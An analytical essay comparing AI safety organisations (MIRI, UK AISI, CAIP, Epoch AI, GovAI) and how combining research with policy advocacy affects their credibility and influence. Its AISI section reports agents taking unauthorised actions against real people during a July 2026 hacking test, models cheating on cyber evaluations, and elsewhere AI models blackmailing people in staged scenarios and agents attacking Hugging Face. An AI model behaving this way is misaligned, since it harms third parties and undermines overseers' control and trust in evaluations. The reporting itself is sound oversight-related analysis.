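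Officials have been willing to hear from MIRI. Bourgon told the 2023 Senate forum that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, and he testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025. Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). MIRI also says that several members of Congress, whom it does not name, told it the book had influenced their thinking. The invitations are weaker evidence of trust than they seem. The Senate forum's title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", so its organisers had sought out people who expected such a scenario.

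By September 2026 some lawmakers wanted something close to what MIRI wants. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a Department of AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill has not become law, and a ban that bound only American developers would fall well short of MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

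MIRI may have helped to bring this about, but other events explain it at least as well. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that on 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction, and that the heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) connected the alarm in Congress with warnings from Anthropic insiders. In *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) credited the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web named three speakers for Sanders's private Senate briefing that month, Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of them from MIRI. However, Perrigo's article appeared the day before Coxon's announcement, so the push for a ban had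 begun before the September panic.

### Whether candour helped or hurt

MIRI's open advocacy, the opposite of what Pielke calls stealth advocacy, has probably protected it from one kind of distrust. The experiments on advocacy suggest that people mind persuasion most when they expected neutral information, and people who have read the book's title won't expect neutrality from MIRI. MIRI also doesn't need to please AI companies, because it can study chips and treaties without their permission.

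Open advocacy can still make readers discount the research. Clark's aside is a mild example, and the civil servants in Doberstein's study gave less credence to sources they saw as ideological. The senators' choice of speakers is also consistent with MIRI's advocacy having counted against it. Sanders was not avoiding the message, since he had quoted expert warnings about extinction at a public forum in April and called for an international treaty. But he may simply have wanted better-known speakers, and Cotra had just helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

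MIRI's newest publicity could make the problem worse. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign about extinction, with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In a LessWrong post, *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) complained that the campaign's video neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. An official who first learns of MIRI through that advertisement will have no reason to suspect that it also employs people who can explain how to inspect a data centre.

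Experimenters could test this directly and cheaply by giving officials the same paper on chip verification and varying whether it was attributed to MIRI, a university or a government laboratory, as Doberstein varied the attribution of research on the minimum wage. They could then ask separately whether the officials believed the engineering and whether they supported a halt. Without such a test, MIRI's invitations to testify show only that officials were willing to listen to it.

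## UK AI Security Institute: research inside a government department

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) work for the government, whereas MIRI has to persuade officials to listen. They test AI models, study how to make them safer and advise ministers. AISI is publicly funded, so it depends on politicians rather than donors for its budget. It also depends on AI companies for the models it tests. It runs no public campaigns.

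### Staff, budget and grants

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its annual budget is £66 million, roughly ten times MIRI's. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It pays less than private companies, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government.

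AISI's leaders know the centre of government well. Henry de Zoete, the director, and Jade Leung, the vice-chair, have both been the prime minister's AI adviser, and Leung also led OpenAI's governance team. Christopher Summerfield, who led the critique of scheming research, is one of AISI's research directors, so doubting the evidence for a danger that AISI studies has evidently not harmed his career there.

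AISI also funds outside research. In October 2024 it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on how society can withstand the effects of AI. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, a fund with several partners, announced its first awards, to 60 projects. By then, new partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

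### Testing by permission

Leading companies voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, sometimes with safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will share a new model, disclose an incident or act when AISI's safety assessment differs from its own.

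The arrangement proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official explaining that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

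The official's explanation had nothing to do with the quality of AISI's work, so better science would not have prevented the interruption. A British law giving AISI a right to test models might not have prevented it either. Most of the companies concerned are American, and a company given conflicting instructions by two governments would probably obey its own. Such a law would be more useful when a company simply prefers not to share a model or is in a hurry to release it.

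### How findings reach ministers

AISI has more ways to reach ministers than any of the nonprofits. It publishes reports, briefs officials and sends staff to international negotiations. A UK government factsheet about AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that ministers will use the report to inform policy, and that AISI's findings feed into daily work with AI companies, national security agencies and other countries.

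Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of his arrival in 2024, colleagues asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, so that the technical details would be right. An outside group would have had to send in comments and hope somebody read them. Irving also says he saw many cases of technical research informing important policy choices, mostly out of public view. He was in a position to know, but outsiders can't check which choices he means or what ministers would otherwise have done.

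The best public evidence is the November 2026 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which AISI's directors wrote about companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors told him that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

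On the same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. But he had reasons besides the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and a cyberattack had just forced some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline. In September he had already told the United Nations that Britain would work towards standards for the most capable AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, says that the letter briefed him on the risks, but not that it changed his plans.

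There seems to be no public case of an AISI finding clearly changing a minister's decision. Proving one would take an earlier draft of the policy, or a minister willing to say what they had intended before reading the evidence. The letter does show that a prime minister was willing to rely on AISI's judgement in front of Parliament, which is good evidence of its credibility with the government.

It also shows how caveats can get lost between researchers and the public. The directors had called themselves "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun people's ability to control it, and Burnham read those words to the committee. AISI's *Technical primer*, issued the same day as the announcement from the prime minister's office, explained that progress might slow down as well as speed up. The announcement hedged in places too, but it quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous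 tipping point", and a reader of that quotation alone would have missed the researchers' plainly stated doubts.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter. A prime minister who found its contents inconvenient could presumably have withheld it, and the public cannot know how much other AISI advice has already been withheld.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI was called the AI *Safety* Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The government said that AISI would concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Kyle also said that AISI's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with these announcements.

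This makes the renaming a useful test of agenda shaping, because ministers announced a political priority on a known date and AISI has published a great deal on both sides of it. The titles and summaries on UK AISI's blog give a rough picture:

| Subject | Before the new name | After the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | No titles | No titles |
| Crime | No titles | Future crimes, fraud, images of child sexual abuse |
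| Cyberattacks | Part of general model tests; no titles with "cyber" | Ten titles with "cyber", all from 2026 |
| Loss of control | Safety cases (arguments that a system is safe) | Self-copying, sabotage, control and alignment |
| Influence on people | Whether AI should behave like a person | Advice to voters, persuasion, flattery of users |

Ministers got the work on crime they had asked for. They do not seem to have ended much existing research, since bias was also missing from the titles of earlier publications, though some general posts may have covered it. Research on losing control of AI, the subject people most associate with the word "safety", grew after the change. AISI also kept studying what chatbots tell voters, which is close to the political topics the government had said it would avoid.

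AISI would probably have studied cyberattacks even if it had kept "Safety" in its name, although the ten titles about them look like the clearest effect of the change. All ten appeared at least a year after the new name, by which time AI models had become much better at hacking and AISI was finding that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete doubled every few months.

Counting titles can also give a misleading picture of AISI's work on safety cases. AISI lists a research publication under that label from June 2025, and Irving explains that AISI split the safety case team into several because different risks needed different kinds of oversight. The blog alone might suggest that ministers had shut the work down, because its last post under the label dates from 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming.

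A list of publications cannot show how many people worked on each subject, or which proposals managers turned down. AISI also grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff, so it could add research on crime without dropping other work. If its budget shrank, a similar instruction from ministers might force it to choose between subjects. On the evidence so far, ministers openly influenced which questions AISI studied, as an elected government is entitled to do with a public laboratory, and there is no sign that they influenced its findings.

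The American institute changed direction more sharply. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test AI for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign rules on American companies. The joint tests described on AISI's blog fit this shift. In late 2024 the two institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. This result suits a government that wants to show America is ahead, but it is more believable because British scientists also put their names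 to it. Scientific cooperation continued in other ways too. UK AISI lists the United States as a member of an international network that finished its first guide to good evaluation practice that month. By October AISI was referring to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently CAISI under a third name.

### Geoffrey Irving on joining and leaving

Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he started at AISI in April 2024, so he compares government with the companies from experience of working in both.

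Irving gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly relative to AI, and that every existing method still had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it. The world therefore needed time, and governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices despite market pressure to hurry. He also thought he could achieve much more at AISI than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers did this kind of work. Of the many people he consulted, all but one agreed.

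Irving had a more personal reason as well. Safety research inside a company also speeds up AI, because it makes the company's models more useful. He thought the benefits outweighed this in many cases, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day", and he was relieved to do work he felt sure was good overall.

Two years later, when he announced that he was leaving, he wrote that he had expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. He called this "a bad take" because there was far more room for independent research than he had seen from inside a company. He now thinks that company safety teams share habits and assumptions that limit them to a narrow range of strategies, and that outside groups could try others. He also thinks that some of AISI's work was good because it happened inside the government, and some simply because AISI was an independent research organisation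 full of talented people.

That distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to combine research and policy work in one organisation. Getting the wording of an international commitment right required someone to be present at the negotiations, but a university or nonprofit could have done much of the research if it had access to the models and could hire the staff.

Irving says less about the drawbacks. He mentions some friction in working for the government, which eased as AISI got results and earned more freedom. He also accepts that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to a frontier model's inner workings. He enjoyed the job's variety but is leaving to concentrate on alignment at a nonprofit he is founding in the San Francisco Bay Area.

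He is moving for family reasons and calls AISI his favourite job so far, so his departure is no evidence that combining research and policy work fails. His decision to work on technical research next, while continuing to advise AISI, is more telling, because he still thinks both that the research is too slow and that governments have a critical role. Both accounts are also recruitment pitches. The first appeared on AISI's website, and in the second he invites experienced researchers to apply for his job. Someone who is recruiting would not dwell on slow approvals or ignored advice, and a junior researcher who left unhappily might tell a different story.

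### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traced 19 such actions to 10 of the test's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

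AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the test within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and contacted other people affected. It made the incident public in August, with a short account for general readers and a longer technical report.

AISI openly acknowledges its own mistakes in the report. It had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models but did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond what the testers intended. But in some runs, an agent misbehaved even when it had the instructions it needed. AISI said it could not yet tell when the agents understood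 that their actions were real.

AISI looks less prepared than its account suggests. It stopped the test an hour after the security alert, but the agents' behaviour had started three days before the alert, on 25 July. And on 21 July, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much milder than acting against strangers, but it was a good reason to recheck what the agents could reach.

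AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed its evaluations, and that it resumed most of its work. This is the clearest public case of an AISI finding changing a decision, though the decision was AISI's own. The incident seems to have influenced AISI's research too. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in a similar way in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

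Anthropic also planned to study the transcripts of its model's behaviour, and AISI intended to have METR independently review what had happened. METR is well qualified, but AISI is one of its donors. If METR accepts this arrangement without comment, it can hardly criticise an AI company for choosing a reviewer that the company helps to fund. METR should at least state how much AISI has given it, and adding a second reviewer that AISI does not fund would be better.

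Nobody seems to have measured how the incident affected trust in AISI, but British politicians did not visibly turn against it. In November the committee of MPs called its work "invaluable", the prime minister quoted its letter, and the Budget provided £500 million for a package that included testing frontier AI. The White House's request to withhold models came within weeks of the disclosure, but the official who explained it gave a different reason, and the administration later withdrew the request. The quick and detailed disclosure probably helped, as did the timing, because AI companies were reporting similar incidents.

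AISI's failure also supported its own warnings, an advantage few organisations have after a mistake. AISI exists to warn that AI agents may do dangerous things nobody asked for, and this was an example. A minister could reasonably conclude both that AISI had been careless and that its warnings deserved more attention. A second incident of the same kind would be much harder to forgive.

### Testing, funding, advising and setting expectations

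On 12 October 2026 AISI took on a further role with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which set out the technical practices it thought AI companies most urgently needed, now that dangers were appearing while models were still in development. AISI wanted to work with the companies to establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

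Seven weeks later, the Prime Minister's Office announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and asked companies to work with AISI on the standards. AISI still had no power to enforce anything. But a voluntary practice that a government endorses can become effectively mandatory, because a company that ignores it and then has an accident will have to explain that decision to customers, legislators and perhaps a court.

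It makes sense for testers to write this kind of guidance. AISI had just learned from its own mistake what happens when nobody watches a cyber test as it runs, and advice based on that experience is more useful than advice from someone who has never run one. But AISI may later judge companies against practices that it chose, and may favour those that its own methods and software can check. It also depends on the same companies for access to their models while it writes the guidance. If a practice would be expensive for Anthropic or OpenAI, AISI has a reason to make it less demanding, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so.

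Advising ministers creates a different conflict of interest, because warning that AI is becoming more dangerous also strengthens the case for a larger AISI. Apollo has a similar interest in recommending services it sells, though no one at AISI stands to get rich. AISI can best guard against this conflict by publishing the evidence behind its warnings, including reassuring results. It has done some of this, for example by reporting in October that removing hazardous material from the training data of biological models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

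The risk that AISI's grants will discourage criticism may be the least noticed problem. Other safety researchers are the people best able to criticise its tests and guidance, and many of them may want its money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a separate reason for caution. They warn AISI against becoming a research funder because it might overstretch its technical staff, but it already funds 60 alignment projects.

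Their own proposals would give AISI still more to do, including helping British companies that test AI become trusted suppliers and setting the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. They admit that this goes beyond AISI's current remit and would need a deliberate political decision. A stake in the success of British testing companies would make it harder for AISI to say that one of them did poor work. One useful safeguard in their plan is that a separate existing body, the UK Accreditation Service, would certify the companies.

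AISI answers to ministers but, unlike a boundary organisation, does not answer separately to the scientific community. Peer review provides some scientific accountability, as when the journal *Science* published AISI's study of how AI persuades people. But journals do not review private briefings or decisions about which companies' practices to recommend. The directors who oversee the testing also sign the letters to the prime minister, so giving these roles to different teams would only partly separate them.

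The MPs on the committee argued that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. That division of responsibility could help, but the first gap they found in Britain's rules was that nobody had defined acceptable harms or set thresholds for risk. Until ministers do so, AISI's engineers will partly decide, through their guidance, how much danger the public should live with.

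Ministers could set those thresholds and let a standards body turn AISI's evidence into formal standards. A research council could award the grants. AISI would then keep testing and advice, the two roles that benefit most from being done together. Dividing the work this way would be slower than letting AISI do everything, which is a serious drawback when the abilities it measures are doubling every few months.

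## Organisations that do only one of the two

METR, Apollo, CAIS, MIRI and AISI all combine research with policy work, so their records alone cannot show whether the combination helps or hurts them. Three organisations that do largely one kind of work offer a comparison. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress, Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress without taking political positions, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy but has no programme for testing models. None of them clearly did better with policymakers than the organisations that do both, and they still faced awkward questions about money.

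### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit and endorse candidates. Its main proposal was a law requiring private audits of the most advanced AI models, backed by a small government office that could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. According to its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, experts at other organisations advised it. It later published 14 research papers on subjects such as whistleblowers and competition with China, but it did no technical safety research.

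In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations that listed what it had done in under two years with about six full-time staff on average. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, run 20 events and written a model bill. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, including changes to keep safety officials financially independent, though none of those bills passed. It had endorsed about a dozen other bills, and was the only listed endorser of one that would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers.

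CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr, later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, using some language from CAIP's candidate survey. Zhang's experiment suggests that an endorsement can badly damage a scientific journal's reputation among supporters of the opposing candidate, but CAIP had no reputation for neutrality to lose.

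Green-Lowe was asking for money when he listed these results. He also said that naming the three offices would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check the most impressive claim. But he admitted that CAIP lost credibility when congressional staff asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its proposals, because nobody at CAIP had the job of finding out. CAIP responded by organising volunteers, and in February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks.

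Having its own laboratory would not have helped CAIP answer those questions, because they were about political support. Research mattered indirectly, because two congressional reports on AI mentioned existential risk only in footnotes, which dismissed it for lack of rigorous evidence. Stronger evidence would have helped CAIP, but it could have cited another organisation's experiments as easily as its own. Nothing in its account suggests that officials turned it away because it had no research arm.

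CAIP struggled to raise money. It needed about $1.6 million a year, mostly for salaries, and had $150,000 left. In 2024, several donors had made six-figure donations after a half-hour video call. In 2025, its funding fell by more than half, and eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy and MIRI. In June, CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve to review important bills. It estimated that restarting would cost $150,000 a month for at least six months, a total of at least $900,000.

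According to Green-Lowe, none of the funders offered a specific criticism. Some said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. A former employee later accepted that CAIP had hired too quickly and lacked important skills, including technical expertise, and that disagreements over direction had contributed to two founders leaving early. Those problems could have put off even a funder who was willing to pay for lobbying.

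CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which also made raising money harder, because donors cannot deduct gifts to such organisations and many foundations avoid funding them. One donor had promised money to a sister charity that CAIP was setting up, but IRS delays held up the gift. CAIS, by contrast, already had a charity when it added a lobbying arm. An established research charity might therefore have helped CAIP survive, though as much for tax reasons as for any interest funders had in experiments.

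Green-Lowe had argued that CAIP should build relationships in advance, so that Congress would turn to it after a disaster or a near miss. The attack on Hugging Face came 13 months after CAIP stopped most of its work. That September, senators called METR's president and Apollo's chief executive to testify at their hearing on rogue AI. Nobody can know whether they would have invited CAIP too if it had still been fully active. First-hand research was an obvious qualification for testifying about a technical incident, although CAIP seems to have managed to edit a draft bill without it.

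### Should the field pay for more advocacy?

Green-Lowe argued in a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that CAIP's closure reflected a wider mistake. He estimated that AI governance in the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. In his view, good policy ideas do not spread or become law by themselves, and most governance research is too abstract to help people trying to pass a bill. He thought early research had been vital to building the field, but that this task was largely complete.

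The argument depends on how governance research influences policy. If it works mainly by making advocates more effective, its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. A better briefing paper, for example, is far more useful if a hundred lobbyists can use it than if only two can. But officials also read research directly and put researchers on drafting committees. Green-Lowe counted people largely by job title, so someone at a research institute who spends half the year advising a regulator would mostly have counted as a researcher. The ratio of 3.6 to one also doesn't show what the right ratio would be.

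The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, revived the argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) and suggested moving to one or even three advocates per researcher. Companies are not applying many safety measures that people already understand, and most influential policymakers may never have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. CeSIA's head was puzzled that nobody had rescued CAIP, whose strategy looked sound, and acknowledged an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work.

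Critics of this view include Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who thinks that acting early could lock in bad rules. Commenters on the essay doubted that today's safety measures would work on future systems. If they are right, advocates would be pressing governments to adopt unfinished methods. Some donors worry that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. The choice between research and advocacy therefore depends partly on how good the available proposals are. The case for advocating incident reporting is stronger than the case for writing a particular safety technique into law, because incident reporting would produce useful information whichever technical theory proves right.

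The essay concedes two points against specialising: organisations that do only advocacy face a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and CeSIA gets some of its invitations because officials see it as a serious organisation. This is one person's experience, but it is more believable coming from someone who argues for more advocacy. Congress seems to have been more open to CAIP, which makes sense because members of Congress need voters and allies, whereas an international civil servant has to answer to many governments at once for inviting an outsider.

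Advocates also need research, but they can use other people's. In every presentation to policymakers, CeSIA's head shows Anthropic's study of *agentic misalignment*, in which AI models blackmailed people in staged scenarios. But an advocate who borrows a result may not know its limits as well as the researchers do, and Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of staged tests would apply to this study.

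Groups that do only policy work can also soften their message to keep access. About ten civil society organisations named no specific AI risk in a joint submission to an international consultation, although most of them had publicly supported a call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the whole document. CeSIA declined to sign and named the risks in its own submission. However, it had also removed the page about AI risks from its website, and its head now regrets this. METR admitted to a similar pressure when it wrote about OpenAI, so giving up research does not remove the pressure.

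### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that estimates how much computing power companies use to train AI models, what the training costs and how quickly the models improve. It does not lobby or recommend policies. According to its *Funders* page, Epoch might estimate how many developers a rule based on computing power would affect, and point out that the threshold must rise over time if the rule is to cover only a few of them. It would not say whether the government should adopt the rule. In Pielke's terms, this makes Epoch a science arbiter, and a stricter one than METR, which recommends how companies should measure and report risk.

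Officials need estimates like these because several laws and bills define the models they cover by computing power, as SB 1047 did. Companies often keep the figure secret, so it has to be estimated from what is known about their chips and training time. Epoch has advised the EU AI Office and Britain's technology department, and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments support, uses its data. Some of Epoch's advice to governments stays private, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions it affected. The AI Office also pays METR and has met Apollo, which suggests that it does not require the organisations that give it technical help to be neutral about policy.

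Epoch's most serious dispute was over a technical benchmark, not policy. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and several of the mathematicians who wrote problems said they had not known OpenAI was involved.

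Tamay Besiroglu, then one of Epoch's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the arrangement. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch was also keeping back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, so it could check the company's results itself.

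When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI cheated. But because OpenAI had seen the answers, people had reason to suspect its higher score, and Epoch's silence about the funding and access made the suspicion worse. If the mathematicians and the public had known about both from the start, they could have taken them into account when judging the 25% figure.

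Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. It lists three projects with OpenAI, including an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and work for Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and two investment firms. It says it cares deeply about being free to publish what it believes, whoever pays. METR refuses industry payments for its risk assessments, whereas Epoch accepts industry funding and relies on readers to notice the disclosure and decide how much to discount the result.

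Epoch gives amounts for roughly $50 million of the donations it has received, and about 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. This includes a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, enough to have kept CAIP running for about 14 years. The two organisations also differed in reputation and management, so the gap in funding doesn't show that funders simply prefer research. But Epoch's donations show how much an organisation can raise from a major funder when it produces data and stays out of politics.

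Avoiding policy work has kept Epoch clear of political conflicts of interest, but it still has commercial ones because it invests part of its own money in semiconductor and AI companies. Epoch argues that these investments will pay off most if AI advances quickly, which is when its work will matter most. Although this hedge is financially sensible, it is awkward for an organisation that forecasts AI progress, because an optimistic forecast could help the companies it has invested in. A diversified portfolio makes the incentive small, but a reasonable outsider could still trust Epoch more if it sold the shares.

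### The Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI is about ten years old and has its main office in London. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 40 full-time staff and spending of $11.9 million, nearly twice the previous year's total. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. GovAI advises governments and AI companies, and unlike Epoch it makes recommendations. For example, its researchers proposed that Britain set up a flexible regulator for advanced AI.

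GovAI gets much of its technical knowledge by working with people who test models. It worked with METR's Chris Painter and outside scientists on STREAM, a standard for how companies should report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. For a separate study, biologists and professional forecasters estimated how AI would affect the risk of an epidemic. The study found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

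Its researchers also turn other people's measurements into estimates that a minister can use. Luca Righetti, for example, tried to work out how much more dangerous the world becomes if an AI system passes a model test, which the test itself does not measure. He estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of all science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, or about 1.4 million for each additional epidemic. Eleven outside reviewers produced similar middle estimates but were very uncertain.

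A policy institute can do this work without testing models, but the arithmetic is useful only if somebody can measure the 10-point increase, which a multiple-choice test like WMDP cannot do. If the evaluators measure it wrongly, GovAI's estimate will be wrong too, and its researchers are less likely to notice than the people who ran the test. But GovAI has no benchmark of its own to defend, so it may find it easier to say that officials can learn little about real danger from a popular test.

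Its access to rule-making has been at least as good as the hybrids'. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on which Apollo and many other organisations only sent comments. He worked on the part about models that pose *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for dangers that could spread across society. Other staff gave the European Commission's science service expert opinions on which systems the act should cover. Anderljung's appointment shows that the Commission trusted someone from an institute without a laboratory to help write technical rules, although it is unclear from the appointment which clauses he influenced, since several other experts shared the drafting.

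Much of the code concerns how a company should organise its decisions about risk, and GovAI had already published a good deal on that subject. That may explain why GovAI did not need a testing programme. GovAI also has a conflict like METR's, because it advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, one of its directors helped to write the code those frameworks must satisfy, and in 2026 it planned research on how companies could comply. The same expertise is useful in all of this work. But if a company followed GovAI's advice and a regulator later found the company's framework inadequate, GovAI would not be the right organisation to judge who was mistaken.

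Policymakers' interests clearly influence what GovAI studies. As it expanded its work on American policy, it took up export promotion, the effects of AI on jobs and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The data-centre study found that total costs there were about the same as in the United States, so lower costs probably did not explain why American companies wanted to build in the Gulf. Its author called the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a centre of the size studied in the Emirates. Officials could obviously use the finding, but nothing suggests that GovAI adjusted it to please them.

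### Moving people instead of joining organisations

A government can also get technical advice by bringing in experts for a year or two, so a research organisation does not have to run a policy department. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973. TechCongress places technologists there, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow works for the office rather than a campaign, can sit in on private discussions, and can tell a senator which of two conflicting briefings has better evidence.

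Few figures show how much difference this makes. GovAI, whose three-month fellowships mostly train people in research, reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. Former fellows have gone to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But GovAI had 18,000 applications in 2025 for around 80 places, and many of the people it chose might have built the same careers without it. A placement programme could find out more by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

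GovAI also lends staff to public bodies, including the British technology department and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *The invisible side of AI governance* argues that people who care about AI safety undervalue this kind of work inside ministries and international organisations because it is less visible than open letters and press coverage. Irving's experience supports the point. He could correct the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments because he was already at AISI. But the less visible the work is, the harder it is for the public to see whose views influence a policy.

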